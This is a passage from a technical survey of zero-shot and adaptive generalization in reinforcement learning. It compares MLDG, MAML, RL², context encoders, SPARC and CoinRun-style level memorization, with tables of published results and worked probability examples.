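Li and colleagues ran their experiments on two classic control problems, with six training environments and three test environments each. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, earning 1 point per step, up to 200. One version of the experiment used nine pole lengths from 0.5 to 4.5, and another varied both pole length and cart mass. The agent saw only positions and velocities, so it wasn't told the length or the mass. It trained for 500 games in each training environment.

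In mountain car, a car with a weak engine has to reach the top of a hill, and must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The height of the hills varied. Each step subtracts 1 point from the score. About 110 steps is a good result when training and test hills are the same, and a run of more than 20,000 steps counts as a failure.

The comparison included training on one randomly chosen environment, joint training on all six, and *undo-bias*. Undo-bias trains a network with a shared part and a part specific to each environment, then keeps only the shared part for the test. The comparison also included two variants of MLDG. The cosine variant rewards agreement between the directions of the gradients, and the gradient-norm variant penalizes any gradient that remains in the held-out environments after the trial step. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times with different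 random splits.

| Method | Cart-pole return, new lengths | Cart-pole return, new lengths and masses | Mountain car failures | Mountain car steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random environment | 133.7 | 98.2 | 55% | 191 |
| Joint training | 97.4 | 144.2 | 5% | 141 |
| Undo-bias | 113.5 | 150.5 | 8% | 124 |
| MLDG | 165.3 | 170.8 | 5% | 126 |
| MLDG, cosine variant | 129.6 | 147.8 | 0% | 312 |
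| MLDG, gradient-norm variant | 175.3 | 165.0 | 100% | none |

MLDG clearly beat joint training on cart-pole. When only the pole length varied, joint training did even worse than training on a single environment, though its reported spread was ±73, against ±3 for MLDG. Li and colleagues suggest that training a policy on the average reward from several distinct problems can hurt its performance. MLDG's advantage may therefore come partly from more reliable training, and not only from better generalization. The two are hard to separate without each method's scores on the training poles.

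The results on mountain car are closer. MLDG failed as rarely as joint training and needed about 16 fewer steps when it succeeded. Undo-bias was marginally faster but failed slightly more often. The step counts exclude failures, so a method that fails on the hardest hills can appear faster.

The variants' results make it hard to credit gradient agreement itself. The cosine variant rewards agreement most explicitly, but it did worse than plain MLDG on both versions of cart-pole. On mountain car it never failed, but it took more than twice as long. The gradient-norm variant was the best method on one test and failed every run on another. It may have failed because the gradient can also be small when a policy is so bad that no small change would help, as when the car never gets near the top.

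A separate test on images gives better evidence that the trial step helps. The domains were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and accuracy in an unseen style averaged 67.2% for joint training, 67.9% for MLDG without the trial step (α set to 0), and 70.0% for full MLDG. The control experiments did not test MLDG without the trial step. They were also small, using networks with one hidden layer, and many of the random test lengths would have fallen between lengths the agent had trained on.

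### Pretraining and fine-tuning against meta-learning

Joint training can also prepare an agent to adapt later. The agent first trains on all the environments together, then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning in the new one. If this works as well as MAML, the added complexity of MAML's outer loop is hard to justify.

Finn and colleagues found that MAML adapted much faster on their running tasks than a jointly trained policy, which in some cases was a worse starting point than random weights. The reason is easier to see in a simpler test, where a network had to fit a new sine wave from five points. After one gradient step, the squared error was 0.67 starting from MAML's weights and 2.41 starting from jointly trained ones. The waves differed in height and phase, so the correct output for the same input varied from wave to wave, and joint training had taught the network something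 close to the average wave.

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, suspected that such results depended on tests that varied a single task, such as changing a robot's running direction. They compared the methods on problems that differed more and that the agent could identify from a single image. For the gradient-based method, they used Reptile, a simpler relative of first-order MAML. Reptile takes several ordinary training steps in one environment and then moves the starting weights part of the way toward the resulting weights.

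They used three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Training | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 new levels, 2 million steps each | Fine-tuning after joint training did best |
| RLBench, a simulated robot arm | 10 tasks, such as picking up cups | 1 new task, in five different splits | Fine-tuning matched Reptile, and both beat training from scratch |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 new games, 100,000 steps each | Mixed results, with training from scratch competitive |

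PEARL, which adapts by inferring a context, did poorly on RLBench and Atari. Mandi and colleagues concluded that joint pretraining followed by fine-tuning performs at least as well as meta-reinforcement learning, with less computation. The Atari results are weaker evidence than the other two sets of results, because none of the pretrained agents had a consistent advantage over an untrained one. Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that 10 training tasks may be too few to learn good general representations.

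The comparison does not favor fast adaptation either. On CoinRun, Reptile's inner loop had three rounds of training, while the test allowed about 30, based on the reported 65,536 steps per round. The agent was therefore tested over a much longer adaptation period than it had been prepared for.

Whether the agent can see which environment it is in could help explain the disagreement with the 2017 results. When the running direction is hidden, joint training has to average over incompatible behaviors and leaves a poor starting point. A single network can learn a different behavior for each game if the games look different on the screen. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mandi and colleagues cite earlier work in which joint training with fine-tuning also performed about as well as meta-learning on the older benchmarks, where the agent observes numbers instead of images.

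Their learning curves begin before any adaptation, so they include zero-shot scores. On Atari, Reptile, PEARL and joint training started from similar scores, better than random on some games, and Mandi and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training games rather than to meta-training. On CoinRun, adding training levels raised the jointly trained agent's zero-shot score more than it raised Reptile's. As in the example with one weight, training for later adaptation did not help an agent that never adapts.

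### Scores before adaptation in recent work

Several later comparisons do not score meta-learned policies before they adapt. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) tests domain-randomized policies directly in unseen environments, but scores MAML only after it has updated on a set of practice episodes there. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) similarly lets its meta-learning agents update their weights on a few episodes in an unfamiliar computer network before they are tested on attacking it, while all the other agents act as fixed policies. If a meta-learning agent wins under these rules, its advantage could be due to its training or to the additional data. Scoring it before the update as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

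MAML also remains a common baseline on Meta-World, a benchmark of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. *METTA* (2026), for example, compares against it. The benchmark's harder versions, ML10 and ML45, test agents on kinds of manipulation absent from training, and adapting at test time has not solved these unfamiliar tasks. *Meta-World+* (2025) found that MAML and the recurrent method RL² both had modest success on them, with no statistical difference between the two methods under the second version of the benchmark's rewards. MetaBFM, the adaptive agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, performed comparably to standard meta-reinforcement learning on ML45's 45 training tasks but failed on the five new ones.

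Outside reinforcement learning, *DGS-MLDG* (2026) and *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (2026) apply MLDG to detecting faked speech, where the trained model faces unseen kinds of data without further training. *DGS-MLDG* reports that the gradients of MLDG's two groups often conflict and slow training, which suggests that rewarding agreement does not reliably produce it. The cart-pole and mountain-car experiments still appear to be the most direct test of the idea for zero-shot reinforcement learning.

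Other recent work does score agents without adaptation, but it changes the training environments or data. *Fast and Robust* (2025) compares ways of selecting training environments by testing domain-randomized policies on physical settings outside the training range. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses gradients that measure how the next state and the reward change with the context, rather than how the loss changes with the weights. For example, an object that falls from rest for a tenth of a second reaches 0.98 meters per second when gravity is 9.8, and each additional unit of gravity adds 0.1. From one recorded fall and that rate of change, a program can calculate the speed when gravity is 10.8 and add the result to the training data.

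The agent then trains on estimated experience from nearby environments that it never visited. In the experiments, this improved performance outside the training range. The method requires the context to be a set of adjustable numbers, and the physics and rewards to change smoothly with them, so it could not work with the seed of a CoinRun level as the context.

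## Recurrent methods: a fixed network that adjusts through memory

Recurrent methods keep a network's weights fixed after training and let the agent adjust through its memory, whereas MAML changes the weights in every new environment. This memory is a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, which the network updates at every step and uses to choose the next action. Two agents with identical weights can therefore behave differently if they have had different experiences. The same design can produce an adaptive agent or a zero-shot one, depending on what enters the memory and when the agent clears it.

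### RL²: a learning algorithm in the hidden state

Two groups published the standard version in the same month: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. In RL², the network receives the current state s, its own previous action a, the reward r that this action earned, and a flag d that shows whether the episode has just ended. It combines them with the old hidden state h to produce a new one, and the new one determines the probabilities of the next action:

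$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The agent keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next and clears it only at the end of a trial, when a new environment begins. Without the flag that marks the end of each episode, the network might treat the return to the starting position as a result of the agent's last action.

The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the whole trial as one long episode. It changes the weights θ to increase the total return over all episodes in the trial (K = 0). This objective has no separate term for exploration or inference, but an agent that finds a hidden goal early can collect more reward in the rest of the trial, so training favors weights that make the network search and then remember. In effect, a slow learning algorithm that adjusts the weights over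 many trials produces a fast one that runs in the hidden state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the inner and outer loops remain distinct in theory, even though a single network represents the policy.

Both groups tested the idea on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers that pay out with different unknown probabilities. Wang and colleagues' simplest test had two levers and 100 pulls. They trained the network on 20,000 such problems, then fixed its weights and tested it on 300 new ones. It lost less reward than two standard hand-designed algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results come from the best 5 of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they don't show how well a typical training run would do.

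When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance on every bandit task. A lever looks the same whether or not it has just produced a reward, so the network had no other way to learn which lever was better.

Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on harder bandits. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, RL² earned 6.7 on average and the Gittins index earned 6.6. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² earned 439 and the Gittins index earned 464. To find out why RL² fell short, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, and it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the outer loop had found. Longer trials seem to make outer-loop training harder. On small random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, RL² beat every hand-designed method over 10 episodes (156 against 150 for the best of them)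 but lost to the best one over 100 episodes (1,914 against 1,974).

### Turning RL² into a zero-shot policy

RL² becomes a zero-shot agent if the designer removes the reward from the network's inputs and clears the hidden state after every episode. The outer loop then maximizes the expected return of a single episode, which is the zero-shot objective. Both changes must also apply during training, because a network that learned to rely on rewards would behave unpredictably without them.

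The agent can still observe the state and its own previous action, which is often enough to infer the physics. Suppose a robot must cross a floor that is either slippery or dry. In training, 20% of the floors were slippery. At each step, the robot slips with probability 0.6 on a slippery floor and 0.1 on a dry one. It can detect a slip without any reward by comparing the movement it attempted with the one it observes.

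Let b be the probability that the floor is slippery, given everything the robot has observed so far. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability after a slip:

$$b' = \frac{0.6\,b}{0.6\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)}$$

After a firm step, the two likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.9 instead. One slip raises b from 0.2 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6.

Suppose that slips are equally likely at any speed but do more harm at high speed. Walking fast is worth 1 on average on a dry floor and −1 on a slippery one, while walking slowly is worth 0.4 on either. If the robot assigns probability b to the floor being slippery, the expected value of walking fast is 1 − 2b, so it should walk fast only when b is below 0.3.

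| What the robot has observed | Probability of a slippery floor | Value of walking fast | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.60 | Fast |
| One slip | 0.60 | −0.20 | Slow |
| Two slips | 0.90 | −0.80 | Slow |
| One slip, then one firm step | 0.40 | 0.20 | Slow |
| One slip, then two firm steps | 0.23 | 0.54 | Fast |

A recurrent network can choose the right speed without calculating b explicitly, as long as its hidden state retains enough about past steps. Training encourages it to retain this information because the right speed earns more reward. The weights are the same in every row of the table.

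As in the corridor, clearing the memory hurts performance only if the agent returns to the same environment. After two slips, an adaptive agent would start its second crossing at b = 0.9 and walk slowly, while the zero-shot agent goes back to b = 0.2 and walks fast.

The first row depends entirely on the training environments. The robot starts fast, even in an ice rink, because most training floors were dry. If *all* the training floors had been dry, b would start at 0, and the formula would keep it at 0 after any number of slips. A real network wouldn't follow the formula exactly, but its training would not have rewarded slowing down.

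### RL² against plain training

An early test of whether memory improves performance in new environments had discouraging results. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared RL² with two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, and with EPOpt, which aims for a robust policy by training mostly on the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns. The comparison used six simulated control problems, including cart-pole, mountain car and two walking robots, and varied physical parameters such as force, mass and friction.

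Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes, which for RL² meant 7,500 trials of two episodes each. In testing, only the second episode of each RL² trial counted. RL² therefore had the advantage of a practice episode and was not tested zero-shot.

| Method | Success in one fixed environment | Success in similar environments | Success in different environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, no memory | 78% | 77% | 64% |
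| A2C, memory cleared after each episode | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| PPO, no memory | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| PPO, memory cleared after each episode | 27% | 41% | 22% |
| EPOpt with PPO, no memory | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| EPOpt with A2C, no memory | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

"Similar" means training and test parameters came from the same range. The last column combines three cases in which they did not. In two of those cases, the agents had trained in only one environment.

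Plain training on varied environments did much better than RL², even though RL² had a practice episode. The first column suggests that RL² often failed for a more basic reason than poor adaptation, because it learned poorly even when the environment never changed and the agent had nothing to adapt to. Packer and colleagues describe it as difficult to train and inefficient with data. Their results are good evidence of that, but weaker evidence about how a well-trained RL² agent would generalize. RL² with A2C learned to make the simulated cheetah walk in the fixed environment but struggled once the parameters varied. It generalized well on only one problem, keeping a pendulum upright, where it succeeded nearly every time in the fixed environment and in similar ones, and 82% of the time in different ones.

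The rows with memory cleared after each episode are close to the zero-shot design described above, since these networks receive no rewards and start each episode afresh. They receive only states, not their previous actions. Memory did not improve A2C's results in new environments, and PPO trained badly with it. Memory may have been of little use in some of these problems. A2C without memory balanced the cart-pole in every similar environment and in 94% of the different ones, so one fixed way of pushing the cart seems to work for almost any pole.

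### Context encoders

In RL², only the returns train the network to identify the environment. Other methods give this job, often called *task inference*, to a separate network called a *context encoder*. The encoder takes in recent experience and outputs a short vector z that describes the environment. The policy receives z alongside the current state.

This lets the encoder have its own training signal. If a simulator can supply the true parameters, the encoder can learn to estimate them. Otherwise it can learn to produce a z that helps predict what happens next. In the slippery-floor example, a z that distinguishes the two kinds of floor would improve predictions of where the robot ends up after each step.

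At the start of the first episode, however, PEARL's encoder has no data. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over z that training keeps close to a standard normal, so PEARL begins by drawing z at random from the standard normal. The agent then acts as if it had guessed which environment it is in. A random guess is a reasonable way to explore, because the agent learns something when the guess is wrong, but it is a poor choice when the return of the first episode matters. An agent trained to maximize that return would instead choose whatever is best on average, as the robot does when it starts out fast.

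*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer with Disentangled Task Representation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random guess with a description put together from parts. Each environment has two labeled attributes, the goal and the physics, and the encoder produces a separate piece of z for each. Training pushes all environments with the same goal to share a goal piece, and all environments with the same physics to share a physics piece. The method stores a running average of each piece during training. When a familiar goal and familiar physics appear in a new combination, it joins the two stored averages and starts at once.

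In one experiment, combining 20 target speeds with 20 sets of physical parameters gave 400 versions of the simulated cheetah, and the agent trained on about half of them. In this and two other simulated problems, the method's first attempts at unseen combinations clearly beat both PEARL's random guess and a policy trained with domain randomization. They also beat PEARL after it had gathered eight episodes of experience. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the stored averages summarize experience from all of training, while a few episodes in one environment can be misleading.

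The comparison with domain randomization is uneven, though, because the new method receives the test environment's labels and the domain-randomized policy apparently does not. A cheetah given its target speed will do better on its first run than one without it. Using the labels is closer to multi-task learning than to inferring a hidden context.

Wu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on pushing a peg into a square hole tilted by 5 degrees. The real robot's physics had no label in training, so the arm first gathered experience on the real robot with the hole tilted in one direction. It then combined the resulting physics piece with goal pieces learned in simulation, and succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts at the other directions without practicing on them.

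### Removing the practice data but keeping the rewards

In *Meta-DT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse an agent performs when it gets no practice data. Meta-DT is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, and it trains on recorded episodes from many simulated environments. An encoder uses the last few steps to give it a description of the current environment. In the few-shot version, the agent also receives a *prompt*, a segment from its own earlier episodes in that environment. The method picks the segment where the encoder's model made its worst predictions, so that the prompt adds information the encoder missed.

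The zero-shot version of Meta-DT has no prompt, which lowered its returns by about 5% on average across six groups of environments. Four competing methods lost roughly 20% to 35% when they had to start without prior data. Meta-DT's returns fell most, by 10% and 11%, in two problems where the agent had to run in an unknown direction.

However, these agents still learned from test rewards. The recent steps given to the encoder include rewards, and the transformer also takes as input the remaining return, which is a target minus the rewards received so far. Meta-DT's zero-shot version can therefore meet Kirk and colleagues' definition, but not Kenton and colleagues' definition.

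Tests with parts of the system removed show how much the recent history matters. When a four-legged robot had to run in an unknown direction, the average return was 412 for the full system, 369 without the prompt, 290 without the encoder's description and 144 without either. The encoder was thus more useful than the prompt, and removing the prompt lowered the return by only 43 when the encoder's description was kept, compared with 146 when it wasn't. The 5% figure is very weak evidence of how an agent would perform if it couldn't see its rewards at all.

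### Unseen cars and winds

SPARC is a better test of memory without rewards. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained it to drive in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. During training, an encoder compresses the car's true parameters, such as its mass and wheel radius, into a vector for an expert policy. A second network learns to output the same vector from only recent observations and actions. At test time, the agent drives using the second network's estimate, so it needs neither the parameters nor any reward.

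An earlier method, RMA (Rapid Motor Adaptation), trains the expert first and the second network afterward. SPARC trains both together, so the second network has to match a vector that keeps changing. Grooten and colleagues think this may help, because a network that matches a single finished expert can overfit to part of the range of cars.

They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their parameters were, trained on the most ordinary 80% and tested on the rest. The table gives the share of unseen cars with which each agent managed to complete a lap, averaged over three training runs:

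| Agent | Extra input at test time | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | None | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| History, ordinary training | Recent history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| RMA | Recent history | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | Recent history | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Oracle | True parameters | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

SPARC completed more laps than the agent without memory on the first two tracks. On the short Catalunya track, both completed every lap, and the agent without memory was slightly faster. Access to the history did not always help. The agent that simply received its recent history as an extra input did worse than the agent without memory on Grand Valley, and RMA did worse than the agent without memory on the Nürburgring. What the network learns to extract from the history seems to matter at least as much as having access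 to it.

Most surprisingly, the oracle was the fastest agent on all three tracks with familiar cars but completed the fewest laps on two of them with unusual cars. For a related experiment that varied one car's engine power and mass, Grooten and colleagues suggest that SPARC could beat the oracle because the oracle receives no history. That can't fully explain the table, because the agent without memory receives no history either and still completed more laps than the oracle on Grand Valley and Catalunya. Perhaps the oracle learned to rely on the parameter values it is given, so it drives poorly when they are far from those in training.

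The true parameters can also leave out a relevant change in the environment. After a game update changed the physics, the researchers tested agents trained only on the old version. The oracle, whose input described the car but not the new physics, failed to finish with about 10% of the unseen cars on Grand Valley, while SPARC failed with fewer than 5%.

The results under wind were less consistent, and memory clearly helped on only one of three simulated robots. The robots trained under a limited range of winds and were tested on a range twice as wide. On the cheetah, SPARC's average return in unfamiliar winds was 10,018, compared with 5,725 for the agent without memory. On the two-legged walker, the same agents scored 2,528 and 2,496, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. On the one-legged hopper, SPARC scored 1,348, slightly below the 1,367 of the agent that received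 its history directly and well below the oracle's 1,710.

### Separating the effect of memory from the effect of variety

The humanoid experiment by Grigsby and colleagues compares training in one set of conditions with training in many, both with and without an encoder. This separates the effect of varied training from the effect of the encoder, which are easy to confuse. The controllers are behavior foundation models, the reward-free agents used in "zero-shot RL", which work well as long as the environment stays the same.

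ColorGrid, a small test problem, shows how these models fail when the environment varies. The agent moves around a grid in which each cell has a hidden reward. The cell labels it observes are scrambled differently in each environment, so it has to work out both where its movements take it and which cell has the highest reward. A behavior foundation model trained on a single scrambling could adapt to new rewards, but its performance collapsed when it was trained on several. Adding a context encoder allowed it to adapt again, and its performance in unseen environments improved as the number of training tasks grew.

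The encoder reads past states and actions but no rewards. It trains by helping to predict two things, the action that led from one moment to the next and an internal summary of the next moment. Both predictions require some knowledge of the physics. The encoder receives actions after a short delay so that it can't copy the action it is helping to predict from its input.

Grigsby and colleagues then applied the same idea to the humanoid, a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints. Gravity varied from 0.8 to 1.2 times its normal strength, and winds of varying strength blew from every direction. The recorded human motions totaled 4.6 hours. The numbers below are average errors in joint position, so lower is better.

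| Controller | Error, in-distribution physics | Error, out-of-distribution physics |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without varied wind and gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Trained across the full range | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Full range, encoder that predicts the next state | 125.3 | 149.3 |
| Full range, encoder that predicts an internal summary | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Training across the full range raised the in-distribution error by 15.5, and the better encoder removed 11.2 of that, or about 72%. Out of distribution, varied training lowered the error by 43.1, and the better encoder lowered it by only another 5.7. Memory therefore mainly helped recover the precision that the controller had lost by training for many conditions at once, and helped much less in conditions that training had not covered. These results include no measure of variation between runs, so small differences, such as the one between the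 two encoders out of distribution, may not be reliable.

Three other measures, which compare the robot's speed, acceleration and overall distribution of poses with the human motion, show the same pattern. In one recorded example without an encoder, the robot lost its balance, apparently because it got up from the ground as if wind were pushing it from a particular side. The controllers already received a short history of observations and actions, so the encoder probably helped by learning to identify the physics, not merely by providing access to the past.

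### When a network can see rewards but not use them

A network that receives its rewards as input will not necessarily learn from them. In another experiment, Grigsby and colleagues trained a recurrent-style meta-reinforcement learning agent on 10,000 versions of a two-legged walker with different body shapes, motors and friction, rewarding it only for walking forward. The agent walked well on unseen bodies. But when the reward changed to favor walking backward or crouching, it did not adapt, even though it received its rewards as input throughout.

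This is expected, since the outer loop shaped the inner loop for a particular set of environments. Different bodies required different movements in training, so it helped the agent to identify its body. Working out what the reward was for didn't help, because the goal never changed. In Bayesian terms, the agent's prior gave no probability to crouching as the goal. Such an agent counts as adaptive because its memory takes in rewards, but when the goal changes, it behaves much like a zero-shot agent trained to walk.

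MetaBFM, Grigsby and colleagues' hybrid method, can avoid this by estimating the goal outside the policy network, with a regression on the rewards it has received. In this mode, it kept improving on the new goals for much longer than the two episodes of each training trial, but it was noticeably worse than the recurrent agent at ordinary walking. An inner loop trained on one family of goals can be fast and precise within that family, while a general regression is slower but still works outside it.

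### Language-model agents with frozen weights

An agent built on a language model can fit the same description. Reinforcement learning on several environments, such as text games or programming problems, changes the model's weights during training. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the *context window*, the text available to the model as input for its next action, serves as memory, as the hidden state does in a recurrent network.

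An agent is therefore zero-shot if its window is cleared before each attempt and contains no scores, and adaptive if the window holds a record of earlier attempts and their scores.

A success rate over several attempts can rise because the agent learns or because it gets more tries. Suppose an agent whose context window is cleared before every attempt solves each new problem with probability 0.4, independently each time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, without any learning. To measure learning through the context window, a researcher needs to compare the success rate on the third attempt when the agent can read about the first two with the rate when it can't. If the agent succeeds 55% of the time with the record and 40% without it, the record adds 15 percentage points. The relevant rate for zero-shot use is still the first-attempt rate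 of 40%.

The boundary between observations and rewards is especially unclear for these agents. A programming agent may run a set of tests during its first attempt, see that two failed, and correct its code. The test results are observations, and using them is in-episode adaptation. But if training rewarded the agent for passing the same tests, it can also infer most of its reward from the results. To measure how the agent performs without such feedback, a designer has to withhold both the tests and the score.

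## What a limited set of training environments leaves undetermined

Memory helps an agent recognize the differences between environments that mattered during training, but it can't supply information that was missing from the training environments. A training set contains only a tiny share of the levels a game can generate, so two agents can play every training level equally well and behave quite differently on a new one.

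### CoinRun and the number of levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduces CoinRun, a game built to measure how many training levels an agent needs to generalize. The character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact.

Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth got a new level in every episode, about 2 million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels without further learning. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions, for a small three-layer image network and for a deeper one from a system called IMPALA.

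| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of the new levels. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on training levels, while the small one still did 12 points worse. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network as well as the game. When many policies fit the training levels, the network's structure influences which one training finds.

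In a second test, which used mazes, agents needed far more training levels to generalize. The agents had memory and saw only the 9×9 patch of maze around them. Those trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of the training mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and disappeared only at around 128,000.

Cobbe and colleagues cite two other studies from 2018 with similar findings. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that agents in continuous control problems generalized better as the number of training seeds grew. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues found that agents in gridworld mazes could easily memorize specific levels, and that common precautions against this, such as random starting positions, often failed.

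OpenAI later made CoinRun one of the 16 games in Procgen. The games vary different things between levels, such as the colors of the fish in BigFish, the background in Jumper, the walls in Maze and the positions of the keys in Heist. Procgen's standard protocol uses 200 training levels, which falls between the top two rows of the table. The table's numbers don't apply exactly, because Procgen's version of CoinRun and its training length differ from the 2018 experiment. Still, researchers who use this protocol are mostly studying agents that have seen too few levels.

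### What an agent gains by memorizing levels

*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) explains why training favors memorization when levels repeat. An agent that repeats the same actions in the same level gets the same result, so events that are unpredictable across the whole game become predictable within one level. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speedrunning, in which a human player who has memorized a level takes running jumps without checking what is on the other side.

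An agent can recognize a training level by its appearance, such as the background, or by its layout, such as when only one level has two enemies before the first platform. Randomizing the background still leaves the layout as a clue. The agent may also need to remember what it has passed to play well, and it can use that memory to identify the level.

A simple bandit problem, adapted from one in their appendix, shows how much there is to gain. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.6, and nine others pay 1 with probability 0.3. The best general policy always pulls the first lever and earns 0.6 per pull. Now suppose that the agent trains on a single recorded sequence in which the result of every lever at every pull is already fixed. At least one lever pays on nearly every pull:

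$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.7^{9} \approx 0.98$$

An agent can raise its training score from 0.6 to 0.98 by memorizing, for each pull, a lever that gives a reward. If it picks at random among the rewarded levers, it chooses the good lever only about one time in five, so it scores about 0.36 on a new sequence, which is worse than it did before memorizing.

The same pattern appeared in CoinRun, where the coin was worth 10. A standard agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. When it succeeded, the agent trained on unlimited levels took an average of 4.7 more steps than the standard agent on the 500 levels, in episodes of 45 to 50 steps, but only 1.5 more on new levels. This would be expected if the standard agent was speedrunning, but it is weak evidence by itself because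 the times varied so much between levels.

Bertran and colleagues also give a bound on the difference between training and test performance. With n independently drawn training levels and returns that span a range C,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\text{training return} - \text{return over all levels}\big| \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{2\,I}{n}}$$

Here I is the mutual information between the training levels and the policy, which measures how much information the policy contains about the particular levels it trained on. If C is 10, n is 500 and I is 5 nats (about 7 bits), the difference is at most 1.4 on average. Four times as many levels would halve the bound if I stayed the same. I is hard to measure for a deep network, so the formula is mainly a reason to look for training methods that keep I low.

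One method trains ten policies that share image features and memory, each on a different subset of the levels. During training, the average of the ten policies chooses the actions. If only one policy has learned that a blind jump is safe, the agent rarely makes that jump and so gets little reward for it. The method raised the score on new levels to 8.23, closing about half the gap between the standard agent and one trained on unlimited levels.

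### How a visible environment becomes partly hidden

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that even an agent that drew the best possible conclusions from its training levels would still have a problem. The paper gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance, which always shows where the otters are. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so a standard algorithm teaches it to rely on the map and never look through the windows. If it then misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would have been better.

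The robot can see everything about a new zoo on its map, but it lacks the correct rule for reading maps, because many different rules fit all the maps it saw in training. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from having seen too few environments and that seeing more could remove it.

The general argument treats each hypothesis about how unseen levels work as a separate decision process M. Bayes' rule combines the training data D with the agent's prior beliefs to give each hypothesis a probability P(M | D). In a new level, one of these hypotheses is true, and it stays true for the whole episode, but the agent doesn't observe which. If the prior is correct, the expected return of a policy π on new levels is

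$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[R(\pi, M)\big]$$

This is the same quantity an agent would maximize in a game where someone secretly draws M at the start of each episode. The game is partially observable, even when each M is fully observable on its own. Ghosh and colleagues call it the *epistemic POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process).

A fully observable decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, so a standard algorithm can master its training levels without learning anything more complicated. In a partially observable process, the best policy generally needs memory, because early events in the episode contain information about M. The best policy without memory may have to be stochastic.

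Even if one policy is optimal in every environment, as Irpan and Song's condition requires, limited training can leave the agent uncertain what that policy is. For example, a robot that could read any map would be optimal in every zoo, but limited training doesn't determine the policy that would let it do so. The uncertainty is harmless only if a single policy is optimal under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible.

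This theory is hard to apply because it requires a prior, and nobody knows the right probabilities for hypotheses about a video game, let alone a city street. The formula therefore describes what a good policy would maximize but gives no way to calculate it.

### Two doors

Suppose each level has two doors, A and B, and a sign that shows which one is the exit. The agent has learned to read every sign in its training levels correctly. In a new level the sign is unfamiliar, and the agent's training implies a probability of 0.6 that the exit is door A and 0.4 that it is door B. Each wrong try uses one step and returns the agent to the same two doors and the same sign.

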